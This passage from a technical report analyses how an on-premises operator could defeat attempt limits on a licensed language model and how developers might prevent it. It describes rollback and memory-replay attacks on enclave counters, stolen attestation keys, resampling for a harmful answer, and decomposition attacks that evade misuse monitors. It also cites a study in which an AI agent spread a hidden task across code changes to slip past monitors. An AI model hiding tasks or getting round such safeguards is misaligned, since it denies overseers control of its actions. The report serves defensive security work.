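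The hashes matched only when every machine used the same chip type, driver and software. When the researchers compared an H100 with the older A100, none of the hashes matched. The scores differed by only about one part in ten million, so the text may often have been the same, but any difference in the scores changes the hash. The researchers also traced some early mismatches to faulty memory and fixed them by turning on error correction.

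For the three-flag model, the enclave could record the chip type and software version in its saved state and replay a request only where both match. But a customer whose graphics chip fails mid-request might then have to find an identical replacement or ask the developer for help.

### If the answer still varies

A developer who cannot make the model perfectly repeatable can still limit what an operator gains by forcing a crash. The measures below are inferences from the systems above, and none of the sources tests them on a language model.

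The enclave could save the answer as it goes, sealing each block of text and increasing the counter before releasing the block. After a crash, it would resume from the saved text instead of regenerating it, so the company could never see two versions of the same passage. With blocks of 64 pieces, an answer of 500 pieces needs eight increases. On replay-protected flash, these take about 160 milliseconds in total, or 3% of a five-second answer, and a busy server could let several answers share each increase. The company could still cut the power before the first block is saved, for example if the timing suggests a short refusal. The fixed seed still helps in that case, because the new answer will almost always match the old one.

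The enclave could also discard the interrupted answer. After a crash, it would run only the safeguard on the saved request, add a flag if necessary, and return an error. The company would have to send the request again as a new, counted one. Many programs can't discard interrupted work because later steps depend on the result, but a chat user loses only a few seconds. The safeguard would have to give the same verdict each time it ran on the same request, which is not guaranteed because the safeguard is often a model too. If it also checks answers, a crash could suppress a flag that the answer would have triggered. Counting every interrupted request as flagged would prevent this, but a few power cuts would then lock out an honest customer.

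More simply, the enclave could save a replay count with the request and abandon the request after two replays. With three flags, the company would then get at most nine answers to flagged requests, and with p = 0.001 its chance of getting a harmful answer would be at most 0.9%. That is three times the risk with perfect repeatability, but far below the 63% the company could reach with a thousand crashes.

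### Catching a second draw afterwards

Repeatable calculations also let others check an answer later. In EigenAI, the operator signs a receipt with hashes of the request and the output, and publishes it with an encrypted copy of both. Anyone can challenge the result for a limited time. If someone does, a group of verifiers reruns the request inside enclaves, and the operator loses a deposit if the output differs by a single byte.

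This is a deterrent, and its strength depends on money. If G is the operator's gain from cheating, S the deposit and π the chance of a challenge, Ribeiro Alves and colleagues give the expected gain as:

(1 − π)G − πS

Cheating loses money on average when the chance of a challenge, π, is greater than G/(G + S), where G is the gain from cheating and S is the deposit. If the deposit is nine times the gain, any chance above 10% is enough. A deposit may suit a trading program, where both sides can put a price on a wrong answer. It suits dangerous instructions much less well, because the operator still has them after losing the deposit.

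EigenAI's check would also miss the most obvious form of resampling. The person who sends the request chooses the seed, and Ribeiro Alves and colleagues suggest changing it to get a different answer. Each answer passes the check because it matches its declared seed. Limiting attempts requires the enclave to choose the seed.

DiFR checks answers without requiring every byte to match. It works with samplers that give each possible piece of text a score from the model, add random noise computed from the seed, and pick the highest total. The verifier recomputes these totals and measures how far the server's choice t falls short of the verifier's own choice, v:

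gap = (score_v + T × noise_v) − (score_t + T × noise_t)

T is the temperature. If both chose the same piece, the gap is zero. A tiny gap suggests rounding, while large or frequent gaps suggest a different seed or model.

Karvonen and colleagues tested this on three open models with up to 30 billion parameters, collecting about a million pieces of text for each of nine configurations. With the same seed, more than 98% of the pieces matched exactly. For the two smaller models, the verifier could reliably detect a wrong seed using 100 to 500 pieces. For the largest, it could need a few thousand when the honest machines used different types of chip. A single short answer may therefore not contain enough text to detect a wrong seed.

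Checking an answer takes less compute than generating it, because the verifier processes the whole text in one pass, typically with three to five times the throughput. Karvonen and colleagues suggest reducing the compute further by checking a random sample of answers. This works well against a server that always cheats, but if the verifier checks one answer in a hundred, an operator that cheats once has a 99% chance of escaping detection.

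The tolerance for rounding creates another gap. If the company gets a second answer by changing the batch, that answer is also consistent with the seed, and DiFR is designed to accept it. Rinberg and colleagues used the same kind of check to restrict how much stolen data a compromised server could hide in its answers. For a model with 30 billion parameters, they limited the hidden data to less than 0.5% of the information in the traffic, which would slow the theft of a model's weights by a factor of more than 200. That is a serious obstacle to stealing a terabyte of weights, but an operator who wants a compliant answer instead of a refusal may need to change only one word.

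Checking also covers only the answers that the operator submits. If the operator secretly draws a thousand answers, keeps the harmful one and submits the refusal that matches the seed, the verifier finds nothing wrong. A verifier for a proprietary model needs the weights as well as the text, so it would normally be the developer, and an on-premises customer may not want the developer to read its requests. EigenAI avoids this problem by decrypting the records only inside the verifiers' enclaves. Even then, a check can at most detect a second answer after the operator has drawn it. To prevent the draw, the enclave that runs the model has to fix the seed and record the request before the first word appears.

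### Changing one word

A fixed seed protects only against repeating an identical request. If the company adds a single space, the hash of the history changes, which changes the seed, so the answer is a new draw. Keeping the old seed would not help, because the new wording also changes the model's output probabilities. Canetti and colleagues describe the same limit for their resettable prover, where a verifier that changes its next message can get a different continuation of the same conversation. Their proofs remain secure because no continuation reveals the secret, but there is no such assurance for a language model's answer to a reworded request.

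## How have these protections been broken?

The defences described so far need a counter that the operator cannot reset, a program that uses it correctly, and a processor that protects its memory and keys. Researchers have found failures of each kind in real products. None of their attacks targeted a language model, so the effects on the three-flag lock are inferences.

### The manufacturer withdrew the counter

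Intel no longer offers SGX's built-in counters on Linux, which most servers run. It removed the functions from all Linux platforms starting with version 2.9 of its development kit, according to *Unable to find Alternatives to Monotonic Counter Application Programming Interfaces (APIs)*, an Intel support note last reviewed in 2021. They remained in the Windows kit. Intel removed the trusted clock from Linux at the same time. According to the note, some cloud providers use the TPM, the computer's security chip, for counters and a remote source for the time.

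The replacement needs more care than the original. Intel suggests that the enclave reach the outside source through the ordinary part of the application, which the operator controls, so the developer has to make sure the enclave can verify each reply. Otherwise, when the enclave requests the counter's value, the operator can intercept the request and return the number in its old file. If a developer moves an older SGX program to a Linux server and leaves out the counter check, the program has no protection against old files.

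### The program checked the counter at the wrong moment

A working counter doesn't help if the program around it has a flaw. Jangid, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Formal Verification of State Continuity for Enclave Programs*, looked for such flaws with Tamarin, a tool that searches the possible orders of events in a model of a system. It either proves that a property always holds or finds a sequence that violates it. The researchers modelled counters, sealed files, locks, and variables shared between threads. The attacker in their model can start extra copies of an enclave, pause them at any instruction and replay old messages, but cannot break the encryption.

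They found problems in many open-source SGX programs and analysed three in detail:

- **Sawtooth** is a blockchain framework in which each machine waits for a random time and then receives a certificate from its enclave. The machine with the shortest wait adds the next block. In version 1.0.5, the enclave read the counter, compared it with the value recorded at the start of the wait, issued the certificate, and only then increased the counter. An operator could run two enclave processes at once and have both read the counter before either increased it, so both issued a certificate.
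- **SGXEnabledAccess** controls a health provider's access to data from a patient's devices. The patient's equipment sends numbered signals that extend or revoke access, and the enclave should accept only a number higher than the last. An operator could give the same signal to two threads, and both would accept it if they checked the number before either updated it. This could prolong access with an old signal.
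- **BI-SGX** stores sealed medical data under index numbers, but an untrusted database kept track of which number belonged to which file. If a researcher asked for record 7, the operator could supply record 3, and the enclave would accept it because the seal was genuine.

Sawtooth's developers fixed the flaw by increasing the counter at the start of the check, so a second process gets a higher number and fails. For SGXEnabledAccess, Jangid and colleagues added a lock that lets only one thread at a time check and update the number. Tamarin then proved that the corrected versions had the required properties.

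A language-model server could easily have the same flaw as SGXEnabledAccess. It handles many requests at once, and if two threads update the count of flags at the same time, one flag could go uncounted. The proofs would not catch every such mistake because they apply to the researchers' handwritten model of the program, not to its code. The study also excluded side channels, and the Sawtooth model left out the waiting period because Tamarin cannot measure elapsed time.

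### Someone copied the storage

The best-known attack of this kind was on the iPhone 5c. After five wrong passcodes, the phone made its user wait before trying again, at first for a few seconds and eventually for an hour, and the owner could set it to erase its data after ten. An attacker had to guess passcodes on the phone itself, because the key that protected the data depended on a secret built into the main processor. But the phone stored its count of wrong guesses in a separate flash memory chip.

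Skorobogatov (2016), in *The bumpy road towards iPhone 5c NAND mirroring*, regained used passcode attempts on an iPhone 5c by copying its flash chip and restoring the earlier contents after each batch of guesses. Several experts had suggested this method earlier that year, when the FBI was trying to open an iPhone 5c that had belonged to a terrorist suspect, but the FBI's director, James Comey, told reporters, "It doesn't work." Skorobogatov used cheap parts from ordinary electronics suppliers. Encryption did not prevent the attack because the phone was reading its own genuine data.

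According to *Hello Again* (Werling, Prein and colleagues, 2026), Apple, Google and Samsung have since built dedicated hardware for checking PINs, although researchers have found weaknesses in some of those designs too. Werling and colleagues studied the equivalent protection on PCs. Windows lets people log in with a PIN as short as four digits and relies on the TPM to limit guesses. In most modern PCs, the TPM is a program inside the processor with no lasting memory. It stores its encrypted state, including the count of wrong guesses, in a flash chip on the motherboard. On many newer machines, that chip also has replay-protected counters, which should reveal an old copy of the state.

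The researchers found two serious flaws in these counters. When they disturbed the power supply of flash chips from Winbond, a leading manufacturer, the chips leaked the key that authenticates counter messages. AMD's processors did not check that the counter had increased, so a device attached to the wiring could block the increase unnoticed. Two AMD desktops had no replay-protected flash, and restoring an old copy of the chip's contents reset the count. Every Intel system they tested resisted this simple form of the attack.

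A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possibilities. If the TPM allows one guess every ten minutes, as Microsoft documents, trying them all takes about 69 days. Werling and colleagues could make about four guesses a minute by restoring the old state at each restart, which reduces the time to try every PIN to 40 hours.

By November 2026, neither AMD nor Winbond had committed to a fix, though Winbond was considering a change to its chips. Microsoft had agreed to raise the recommended minimum length of a login PIN to six digits, which would extend the worst-case attack time to 168 days but would not prevent the rollback.

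These results weaken the case for replay-protected flash, which looked like the best local counter for a language model because it is fast and durable. Werling and colleagues broke counters closely related to the RPMB memory discussed earlier, and they also cite previous attacks on RPMB. Pairing a flash chip with one processor also makes repairs harder. When the flash chip in one of the researchers' laptops failed, they could not replace it because the processor would not accept a new chip's key. The manufacturer offered only a new mainboard. A developer who paired a counter with each customer's server might also have to replace expensive hardware when a counter failed.

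### The operator replayed running memory

Restoring an old copy of a file or flash chip takes effect only when the program next reads it, usually after a restart. By replaying memory, the operator can return old data to an enclave that is still running.

The first version of SGX, for desktop and laptop computers, could detect when an operator put back old encrypted memory. *SecScale* (2024) explains that each block of protected memory had its own counter, which went up whenever the block changed and was used to encrypt it. Suppose the block holding the three-flag count had its counter at 5 when the count was zero, and the counter has since reached 8. If the operator puts back the old encrypted block, the processor tries to decrypt it using 8 and detects the mismatch.

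The operator might also put back the old counter, since the counters were in ordinary memory too. SGX therefore arranged the counters in a tree, in which each level contained a check on the level below. It kept the top of the tree inside the processor, so an old counter would not match it.

This protection slowed memory reads, because checking a block against the tree could require several more reads, and the tree took up space. Early SGX could protect only 128 or 256 MB of memory, and the smaller version used 32 MB of that for bookkeeping. A model with a billion parameters needs about 1,000 MB even at one byte per parameter.

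Intel dropped the tree on servers because it would have slowed programs that use a lot of memory, according to Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2025) in *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, a design paper that Intel first published in 2021. Each extra level of the tree multiplies the protected memory by eight, so going from 256 MB to the terabyte that newer servers support would have meant checking four more levels. Intel kept the encryption and added other checks that stop software from replaying memory, but Johnson and colleagues state that the server version has no replay protection against hardware attacks.

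Server processors now encrypt each block with a fixed key and the block's address, so the same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted block. An old block put back at its address therefore decrypts correctly. An operator with suitable hardware could record the block that holds the count of flags while it is zero, wait for the model to lock, and put the block back. The enclave would then read a count of zero without restarting.

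Such an attack would defeat PALÆMON, which relies on the processor to protect its memory between restarts. Checking an outside counter before every request might not help either, because the operator could replay only the block that holds the flags, without changing the block that holds the counter's value. The operator would still have to find the right block and replace it at the right moment, and nobody appears to have tried this on a language model.

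AMD, by contrast, started with less protection and added more. According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), the first two versions of AMD's protected virtual machines had no defence even against a hypervisor that replayed memory using software. The third, SEV-SNP, records which virtual machine owns each page of memory and blocks the hypervisor from changing it. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) describes CacheWarp, an attack that got around this by using a faulty processor instruction to roll back part of a running virtual machine's state. The attack needed no special hardware, and AMD has since released a fix.

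### Cheap devices defeated memory encryption and attestation

In 2024 and 2025, researchers published four attacks on server enclaves that began with access to the machine's memory modules. WireTap and TEE.fail came from closely related teams, as did BadRAM and Battering RAM.

| Attack | Equipment cost | Systems affected | What the attacker gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | About $10 | AMD SEV-SNP | A false attestation |
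| Battering RAM (2025) | Under €50 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory | The ability to alter or replay protected memory |
| WireTap (2025) | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX on third-generation Xeon processors with DDR4 memory | A key for signing attestations |
| TEE.fail (2025) | Under $1,000 | Intel SGX and TDX on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6; AMD SEV-SNP on Zen 5; all with DDR5 memory | Intel attestation keys, and secrets from programs on both makers' chips |

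The BadRAM attack made a memory module report twice its real size, so that two addresses led to the same physical location. An attacker could then reach protected memory through the second address. The attack cost about $10 and required access to the module only once (De Meulemeester and Wilke, 2025). AMD responded by checking for duplicate addresses when the machine starts.

Battering RAM got around that check. The attack uses a small device between the processor and the memory module that behaves normally while the machine starts and begins redirecting addresses later, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop it. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that it allows "corruption or replay of encrypted memory", which an operator would need to reset a count in a running enclave. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) notes that on AMD machines the attack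 can also defeat attestation by replaying the state of a different virtual machine.

WireTap and TEE.fail only observe memory. Because the same data always encrypts to the same block, an attacker can learn which encrypted blocks correspond to which values, watch the processor sign something, and work out the signing key. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an overview by an engineer who builds enclave systems, reports that this takes under 45 minutes with WireTap and about 15 minutes with TEE.fail.

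A stolen attestation key is worse for the developer than a reset counter. With the key, the company could falsely attest that a machine runs the approved program, receive the weights from the developer's key server, copy them, and run the copies without an attempt limit.

Checking the graphics chip as well may not prevent this. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) passed NVIDIA's confidential-computing check while running a language-model service with no enclave protection. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own. They did not have to break the graphics chip, because the forged processor attestation hid that the chip was in another computer.

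### Vendors had excluded physical attacks

Intel and AMD both replied that their products were not meant to resist these attacks. Intel (2025) pointed to its 2021 design paper and declined to list the attacks in the public register of vulnerabilities. It took the same position a few weeks later in *TEE.fail* (2025). AMD announced in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations. NVIDIA acknowledged the TEE.fail report and was preparing a statement, according to Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves*.

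The vendors' position is consistent, since they designed these processors for guarded data centres. Chuang and colleagues argue that the problem lies in how people use them. Many services rely on enclaves so that they don't have to trust the machine's owner, and so does a developer who sends a proprietary model to a customer's premises.

A software update can't solve the problem. Intel told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the memory encryption of existing processors that way. Some newer Xeons have an optional mode that stores an authentication code with each block of memory, and Intel recommends it against attacks like Battering RAM. This mode would probably not stop every replay, because an old block would still match its old code if an operator could restore both. Raoul Strackx, one of Ariadne's two designers, and Jethro Beekman reported a potential attack with a replay device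 to Intel in 2025, and Intel ruled that out of scope too. *TEE Anchor* (2026) concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is not realistic.

### Some attacks in 2026 needed no physical access

Shen and Qin attacked AMD's defence against firmware rollback. Each processor contains a secret seed. To get the attestation key for a particular firmware version, the processor hashes the seed repeatedly, with more rounds for older versions. Anyone who has one version's value can hash it further to compute the values for older versions, but can't reverse the hash to compute those for newer ones. A key stolen from outdated firmware therefore shouldn't let an attacker impersonate an up-to-date machine.

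The scheme fails if someone obtains the seed. Shen and Qin extracted it entirely by software on EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. They started from a firmware flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021. AMD had released a fix, but the chip's firmware loader cannot be changed and still accepts the vulnerable version. With the seed, they could forge attestations for any firmware version. AMD replied that it saw no need for action because the attack depended on a flaw it had already disclosed. A developer could respond by refusing to release weights to Milan machines.

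Other findings from 2026 matter less for an attempt limit. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) describes research in which a malicious cloud host could infer data from protected virtual machines by observing their use of shared parts of the processor. This doesn't reset a count, but it might reveal a refusal early enough for the operator to cut the power, which is another reason to record each request before processing it. Intel recommends writing programs so that their memory use does not depend on secrets. In March, a researcher claimed to have extracted an important SGX key from Intel's Gemini Lake processors. Intel (2026) replied that the problem affected only that family, which consists of inexpensive Pentium and Celeron chips that are unlikely to be used for a large model.

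### Remote administrators and people with the machine in hand

A cloud employee with full administrative rights but no access to the building can exploit some of these failures, and someone who can open the machine can exploit nearly all of them.

| Failure | Administrator working remotely | Person with the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Missing counter, or replies the enclave can't verify | Yes | Yes |
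| Program that checks the counter at the wrong moment | Yes | Yes |
| Restored flash chip or blocked counter | Not by the published methods | Yes, on the phones and PCs described above |
| Replayed memory | Only through software flaws such as CacheWarp, which AMD has fixed | Yes, on DDR4 servers |
| Stolen attestation key | Yes, on EPYC Milan | Yes, on most current Intel servers |

Shen and Qin note that, in certain cases, some BadRAM-type memory attacks can be carried out in software, without physical access to the machine. An attestation key also works away from the machine it came from, so a remote administrator could use one that someone else had extracted.

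Developers can do a lot to prevent attacks by remote administrators by fixing bugs in their own programs, requiring current firmware, and refusing processors with known flaws. Large cloud companies make physical attacks difficult with guards, biometric locks and several layers of access control, although a trusted insider with 15 minutes alone at a server might still succeed.

Ordinary attestation does not show where a machine is, so a developer can't tell a guarded server from one on a workbench. Several projects are trying to add this information. Intel has specified a Platform Ownership Endorsement, a signed statement in which a hosting company identifies the processors it controls. The engineer's overview reports that the tools for it had not yet shipped and that AMD had announced no equivalent. In another project, Proof of Cloud, human witnesses confirm that particular machines belong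 to a particular provider. Chuang and colleagues suggest accepting attestations only from a list of processors known to be in secure places, which would exclude attestations signed with keys stolen from other processors.

These measures help a developer who rents servers from a cloud company. They do much less against a customer that runs the model on its own premises, because that customer's processors would have to be on the developer's list. The customer could take as long as it needed to extract the key from one of them.

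## Why is limiting attempts harder for a language model than for a PIN?

A counter that nobody can reset is useful only if the enclave can determine when to increase it. For a PIN this is simple, because every wrong guess counts. Several systems already limit PIN guesses or similar attempts, even when the attacker owns the machine.

### Limits that hold against the machine's owner

Newer iPhones keep the count of wrong passcodes in a separate security chip, and not in the flash chip that an attacker could copy on the iPhone 5c. Apple's *The Secure Enclave* describes the version in devices released since autumn 2020. The chip holds a secret that the phone needs to decrypt the user's data, along with a counter and a maximum number of attempts. When someone enters a passcode, the chip takes three steps:

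1. It increases the counter.
2. If the counter is now above the maximum, for example 10 on an iPhone, it erases the secret, and nobody can decrypt the data again.
3. Otherwise, it checks the passcode. If the passcode is correct, it releases the secret and sets the counter back to zero.

As in Memoir, the record changes before the guess is checked, so cutting the power can't undo a failed guess. A thief who guesses at random has at most a 10 in a million chance of finding a six-digit passcode. According to Apple's *Passcodes and passwords*, the phone also imposes waits, which grow from one minute at the fourth wrong attempt to eight hours at the ninth. Restarting the phone restarts the current wait from the beginning.

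Users of the messaging service Signal who lose a phone can recover an encryption key with a PIN, and Signal has built a limit on guesses that is meant to stop even its own staff from trying every PIN. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes the latest version, SVR3. It uses three groups of enclaves with different hardware, one each in the Microsoft, Google and Amazon clouds. Every guess needs a reply from all three groups, and each group deletes its part of the secret after a fixed number of replies. An attacker who has broken into two of the groups still gets at most that number of guesses, because the third group enforces the limit.

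SVR3's enclaves never seal the count to disk, so an attacker has no old file to restore. They keep it in memory on several machines, so one crash doesn't erase it. Each group of machines can also withstand an attacker who replays the memory of two of them at once. Connell and colleagues put the cost of the servers at a quarter of a cent per user per year. By 2024, Signal had deployed an initial version to millions of users.

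The closest parallel to resampling is an attack on differential privacy, which is used in medical research to release statistics about sensitive records with enough random noise to hide whether any one person's record was included. Each result still reveals a little, so the system stops answering once it has used up a fixed allowance, called a privacy budget. An operator who can rewind the system gets the budget back and can also repeat the same analysis with fresh noise each time. Averaging the results of a hundred runs reduces the noise tenfold.

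*MammothDP* (Kirschte, Peinemann and colleagues, 2026) prevents this for a program that trains prediction models on sensitive data. Its enclave uses Memoir's method and draws all its noise from a fixed seed, so a rerun after a crash adds the same noise.

An earlier system, ElephantDP, updated its protected record only after the computation, which left it open to the kind of timing attack that Memoir prevents. Kirschte and colleagues tested how much running time alone can reveal, using a deliberately tiny dataset. They correctly identified 29% of the runs that included a particular record and wrongly flagged 0.2% of the others. At that false-alarm rate, the privacy guarantee should have limited correct identifications to about 0.22%.

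### What makes a PIN easier to protect

In all three systems, the enclave can easily recognise an attempt. A passcode is either right or wrong, and a privacy-preserving analysis uses up a calculable amount of the budget, whoever runs it. Honest users also need few attempts. A phone's owner mistypes the passcode now and then, a Signal user rarely has to recover a key, and a research team can plan its analyses in advance.

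A PIN lock can limit attempts because a wrong guess is easy to recognize and the owner needs only a few tries. Limiting attempts is harder for a language model because a toxicologist and a poisoner may ask the same question, and a legitimate business may send thousands of requests a day.

A phone can also reset its count of wrong guesses when someone enters the correct passcode, because the passcode shows that the user is entitled to the data. An honest user's mistakes therefore don't accumulate. But no request to a language model proves that its sender is honest. If a harmless request reset the count of flags, the company in the three-flag example could send one after every second attempt and never lock the model. The count has to include every false flag, so an honest customer will eventually reach any fixed limit.

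The enclave also has to count repeated requests. Apple does not count consecutive entries of the same wrong passcode towards the limit for erasing a phone, since a thief learns nothing new by repeating it. But an operator who sends a language model the same request twice gets another sample of its output, which may differ from the first.

### What could the enclave count?

The developer could have the enclave count every request, only flagged requests, or similar requests in groups.

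| What the enclave counts | What it misses | What it has to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Every request | Misuse that fits within an allowance large enough for ordinary work | One number |
| Flagged requests | Forbidden requests that the safeguard doesn't recognise | One number, and perhaps the time of each flag |
| Requests grouped by meaning | Attempts that don't end up in the same group | A summary of each group, and the text of some requests |

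A limit that counts every request includes every attempt, without anyone having to judge the content. But if each attempt has a 0.1% chance of producing a harmful answer, the limit can be at most 10 requests to keep the operator's total chance of getting one below 1%. A business that sends 10,000 requests a day would reach that limit in under two minutes. If the limit were 10,000 a day, an operator who used them all for forbidden requests would almost certainly succeed on the first day. That higher limit would still slow down attacks that need very many requests. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) reports an automated search that used about 660,000 requests, which would have taken 66 days at 10,000 a day.

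Counting only flagged requests allows a much lower limit, but the count is only as accurate as the safeguard's flagging. It also treats all flags alike. With a limit of three, three false flags on unrelated subjects lock the model just as three attempts at the same forbidden task do.

Grouping requests by meaning avoids this problem. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence that does this. The defence represents each request's meaning as a list of numbers, then adds the request to the most similar existing group or starts a new one. When a group reaches five requests, a second language model reads a sample of them together and decides whether they look like an attack. If so, the defence refuses every later request that falls into that group.

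Sabolić and colleagues ran two automated attacks on 35 harmful requests. The attacks got past a safeguard that judged each request alone for 77% and 80% of the requests. Grouping requests reduced these figures to 0% and 9%. It also stopped a version of the attack used by Hughes and colleagues, which keeps sending varied copies of one request. Rewinding makes these attacks easier to run, so the result is relevant to an attempt limit.

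However, Sabolić and colleagues designed two attacks that used knowledge of how the defence worked, and these succeeded for 97% to 100% of the requests. The defence also blocked 3.5% of harmless requests, ten times the 0.35% blocked by the safeguard that judged each request on its own. The researchers built the defence from general-purpose models and tested it on public chat data, so a purpose-built version might do better.

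The enclave would have to protect the groups from rollback as carefully as it protects a count, and save more data.

### Splitting a task into harmless pieces

An operator can also split a forbidden task into requests that each look harmless, then combine the answers. No single request warrants a flag, so the number of flagged requests stays at zero.

Researchers have been building monitors to detect harmful tasks split across conversations since at least 2025. The monitor in *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) looks for clusters of harmful requests across separate conversations, but split tasks often got past it. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (2026) presents a method that searches for earlier requests with the same hidden goal, even if they are worded very differently. The method is meant for finding suspicious activity, not as a complete defence, partly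 because it may block too much and because attackers can spread the pieces over several accounts.

Giving a monitor more history is not always enough to catch misuse. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) cites an experiment by Hills and colleagues in which an AI agent spread a hidden task over several proposed changes to a program. Only a monitor that kept a running record of suspicious signs caught the task, while monitors that just saw more of the history missed it.

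*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) calculates how well any monitor can do when it can't tell which requests come from the same person. Suppose that for every piece an attacker needs, nine honest users ask for the same thing, and nothing distinguishes the ten requests. To stop the attack half the time, the monitor has to block half of the requests for at least one piece. On average, 4.5 of the five requests it blocks will come from honest users.

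Retries make the monitor's task harder. If the task has m pieces, the monitor allows each request with probability r, and the attacker can try R times for each piece, the chance of getting them all is:

(1 − (1 − r)^R)^m

With four pieces and r = 0.5, the attacker's chance is about 6% with one try per piece and 88% with five.

Sun and colleagues tested ten monitors on 91 programming tasks, using 11,393 honest requests for the same pieces of code that the attacks needed. No monitor stopped the attacks without blocking more than 1% of these requests or more than 0.5% of unrelated ones. They conclude that a defence needs something more, such as reliable identities, a cost for creating new ones, or control over how people use the answers.

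When a developer licenses a model to one company, every request on the licensed servers comes from the same customer, which makes related attempts easier to link. But a large company may have thousands of employees, and their unrelated requests could together look like the pieces of a forbidden task.

### How many false flags must a limit allow?

Suppose a company sends 10,000 honest requests a day and the safeguard wrongly flags 0.1% of them, or 10 a day on average. A limit of three flags would lock the company out in about seven hours. The developer would also have to set a daily limit somewhat above 10, because the number of false flags varies from day to day. If false flags are independent, a limit of 20 a day would lock the company out on about one day in 290, or a little more than once a year. In practice, false flags probably come in bursts, for example when a hospital is dealing with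 a poisoning case, so lockouts would be more frequent.

An operator who uses the whole allowance for forbidden requests gets 20 tries a day. If each try has a probability of p = 0.001 of producing a harmful answer, the operator has about a 2% chance of getting at least one in a day. Over 100 days and 2,000 tries, that chance rises to 86%, even if the operator never rewinds the model.

This calculation assumes that the safeguard flags every forbidden request and that flags are only counted, so the model still answers. If the safeguard also blocks the requests it flags, p becomes the chance that a request gets past both the safeguard and the model. The results are the same as long as every failed try produces a flag. If only half of the failed tries do, the operator gets about 40 tries a day, and its chance of success over 100 days is 98%.

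A lifetime limit caps the operator's total number of tries rather than its tries per day. For a busy customer, this limit has to be large. The honest company collects about 1,000 false flags over 100 days, so the developer might set a limit of 1,100 for that period. This gives the operator fewer tries than the 2,000 it would get at 20 a day, because busy and quiet days partly cancel out. But the operator could use all 1,100 on the first day, before anyone noticed, so a developer could apply a daily limit as well.

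| Limit | False flags from an honest customer | Operator's tries in 100 days | Operator's chance if p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 a day | 10 a day | 2,000 | 86% |
| 1,100 in 100 days | About 1,000 in 100 days | 1,100 | 67% |
| 20 in 100 days | 10 in 100 days, with a safeguard that makes 100 times fewer mistakes | 20 | 2% |
| 3 in total | Almost none | 3 | 0.3% |

The honest customer's false flags set a minimum for any limit. If the customer sends V requests a day for T days and the safeguard wrongly flags a fraction f of them, the limit must be at least about fVT. An operator who uses all of these as tries succeeds with a probability of about:

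1 − e^(−pfVT)

In the example, pfVT equals 1 over 100 days, so the operator's chance is at least 63% however the developer arranges the limit. To reduce it to 1%, the developer must make pf 100 times smaller. Halving the safeguard's rate of false flags helps as much as halving how often the model complies. With the 0.35% error rate that Sabolić and colleagues measured for single requests, the operator's chance over 100 days would be at least 97%.

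By the same formula, a customer that sends 10 requests a day would trigger about one false flag in 100 days. A limit of five flags in that period would rarely lock the customer out, and would give an operator only a 0.5% chance of evading the safeguard. Attempt limits therefore suit specialised models with few users better than general assistants for large companies.

A daily limit also needs a clock that the operator can't set forward. The enclave could avoid needing a clock by allowing 20 flags per 10,000 requests, but then the operator could send harmless requests to get more tries. A server handling ten requests a second gets through 10,000 in 17 minutes, so the operator could make its 2,000 tries in about 28 hours instead of 100 days.

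### What happens when the limit locks out honest users?

PIN systems can be strict because a lockout does limited damage. If Signal's enclaves delete a user's secret, the user's phone normally still has a copy and can create a new backup, so only someone who has also lost the phone loses the key. A company that runs its daily work on a model would face a larger disruption and would ask the developer to unlock it. If the customer is dishonest, each unlock gives them 20 more tries.

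A milder penalty is to make the user wait, as the iPhone does. Its waits from the fourth to the ninth wrong attempt add up to more than 12 hours, which stops a thief from guessing quickly but leaves the owner's data intact. On a shared model, however, one employee's flagged requests would make everyone wait. The developer's staff could instead review flagged requests before locking anything. They could manage ten a day, but the customer would have to let them read the requests.

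Someone may also trigger a lockout on purpose. Signal guards against this by requiring users to prove their identity, for example with a code sent by text message, before they can use up any PIN guesses. A company that puts a licensed model behind a public chatbot has no such protection, so any visitor could send 20 forbidden requests and shut the model down for the day. Grouping has a similar weakness, because an attacker can make the defence block an ordinary subject for everyone. In tests by Sabolić and colleagues, an attacker who sent only 250 requests, 0.1% of the traffic, added 5.2 percentage points to the share of harmless requests blocked.

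Giving each user a separate allowance limits the damage one person can do. But an on-premises operator decides who counts as a user. If it registers 1,000 employees with three flags each, it has 3,000 tries and a 95% chance of success. The developer would need an independent way to check that the employees exist.

### Services that promise to keep no record

Many business customers want their AI provider to keep nothing they send. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a policy of not keeping prompts or answers after processing a request. OpenAI acknowledges that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, while its existing safety systems for these customers judge each interaction alone.

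In August 2026, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, a system that looks for patterns across interactions without breaking the promise. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that the system would send OpenAI only a narrowly defined safety signal. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* reports that customers investigate the alerts in their own systems. This could work well when an employee misuses the model without the employer's knowledge. It would not work against the company in the three-flag example, because that company would be investigating itself.

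Anthropic at first took the opposite approach and required business customers to accept 30 days of data retention for its most capable models. The Next Web reports that Anthropic expected the policy to be unpopular but considered retention essential for catching attacks that span multiple requests. In September, CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reported that Anthropic had dropped the requirement after businesses objected. Anthropic is now introducing a system that lets customers keep the monitoring data in cloud storage they control. If the customer is the suspect, these records also need protection against rollback.

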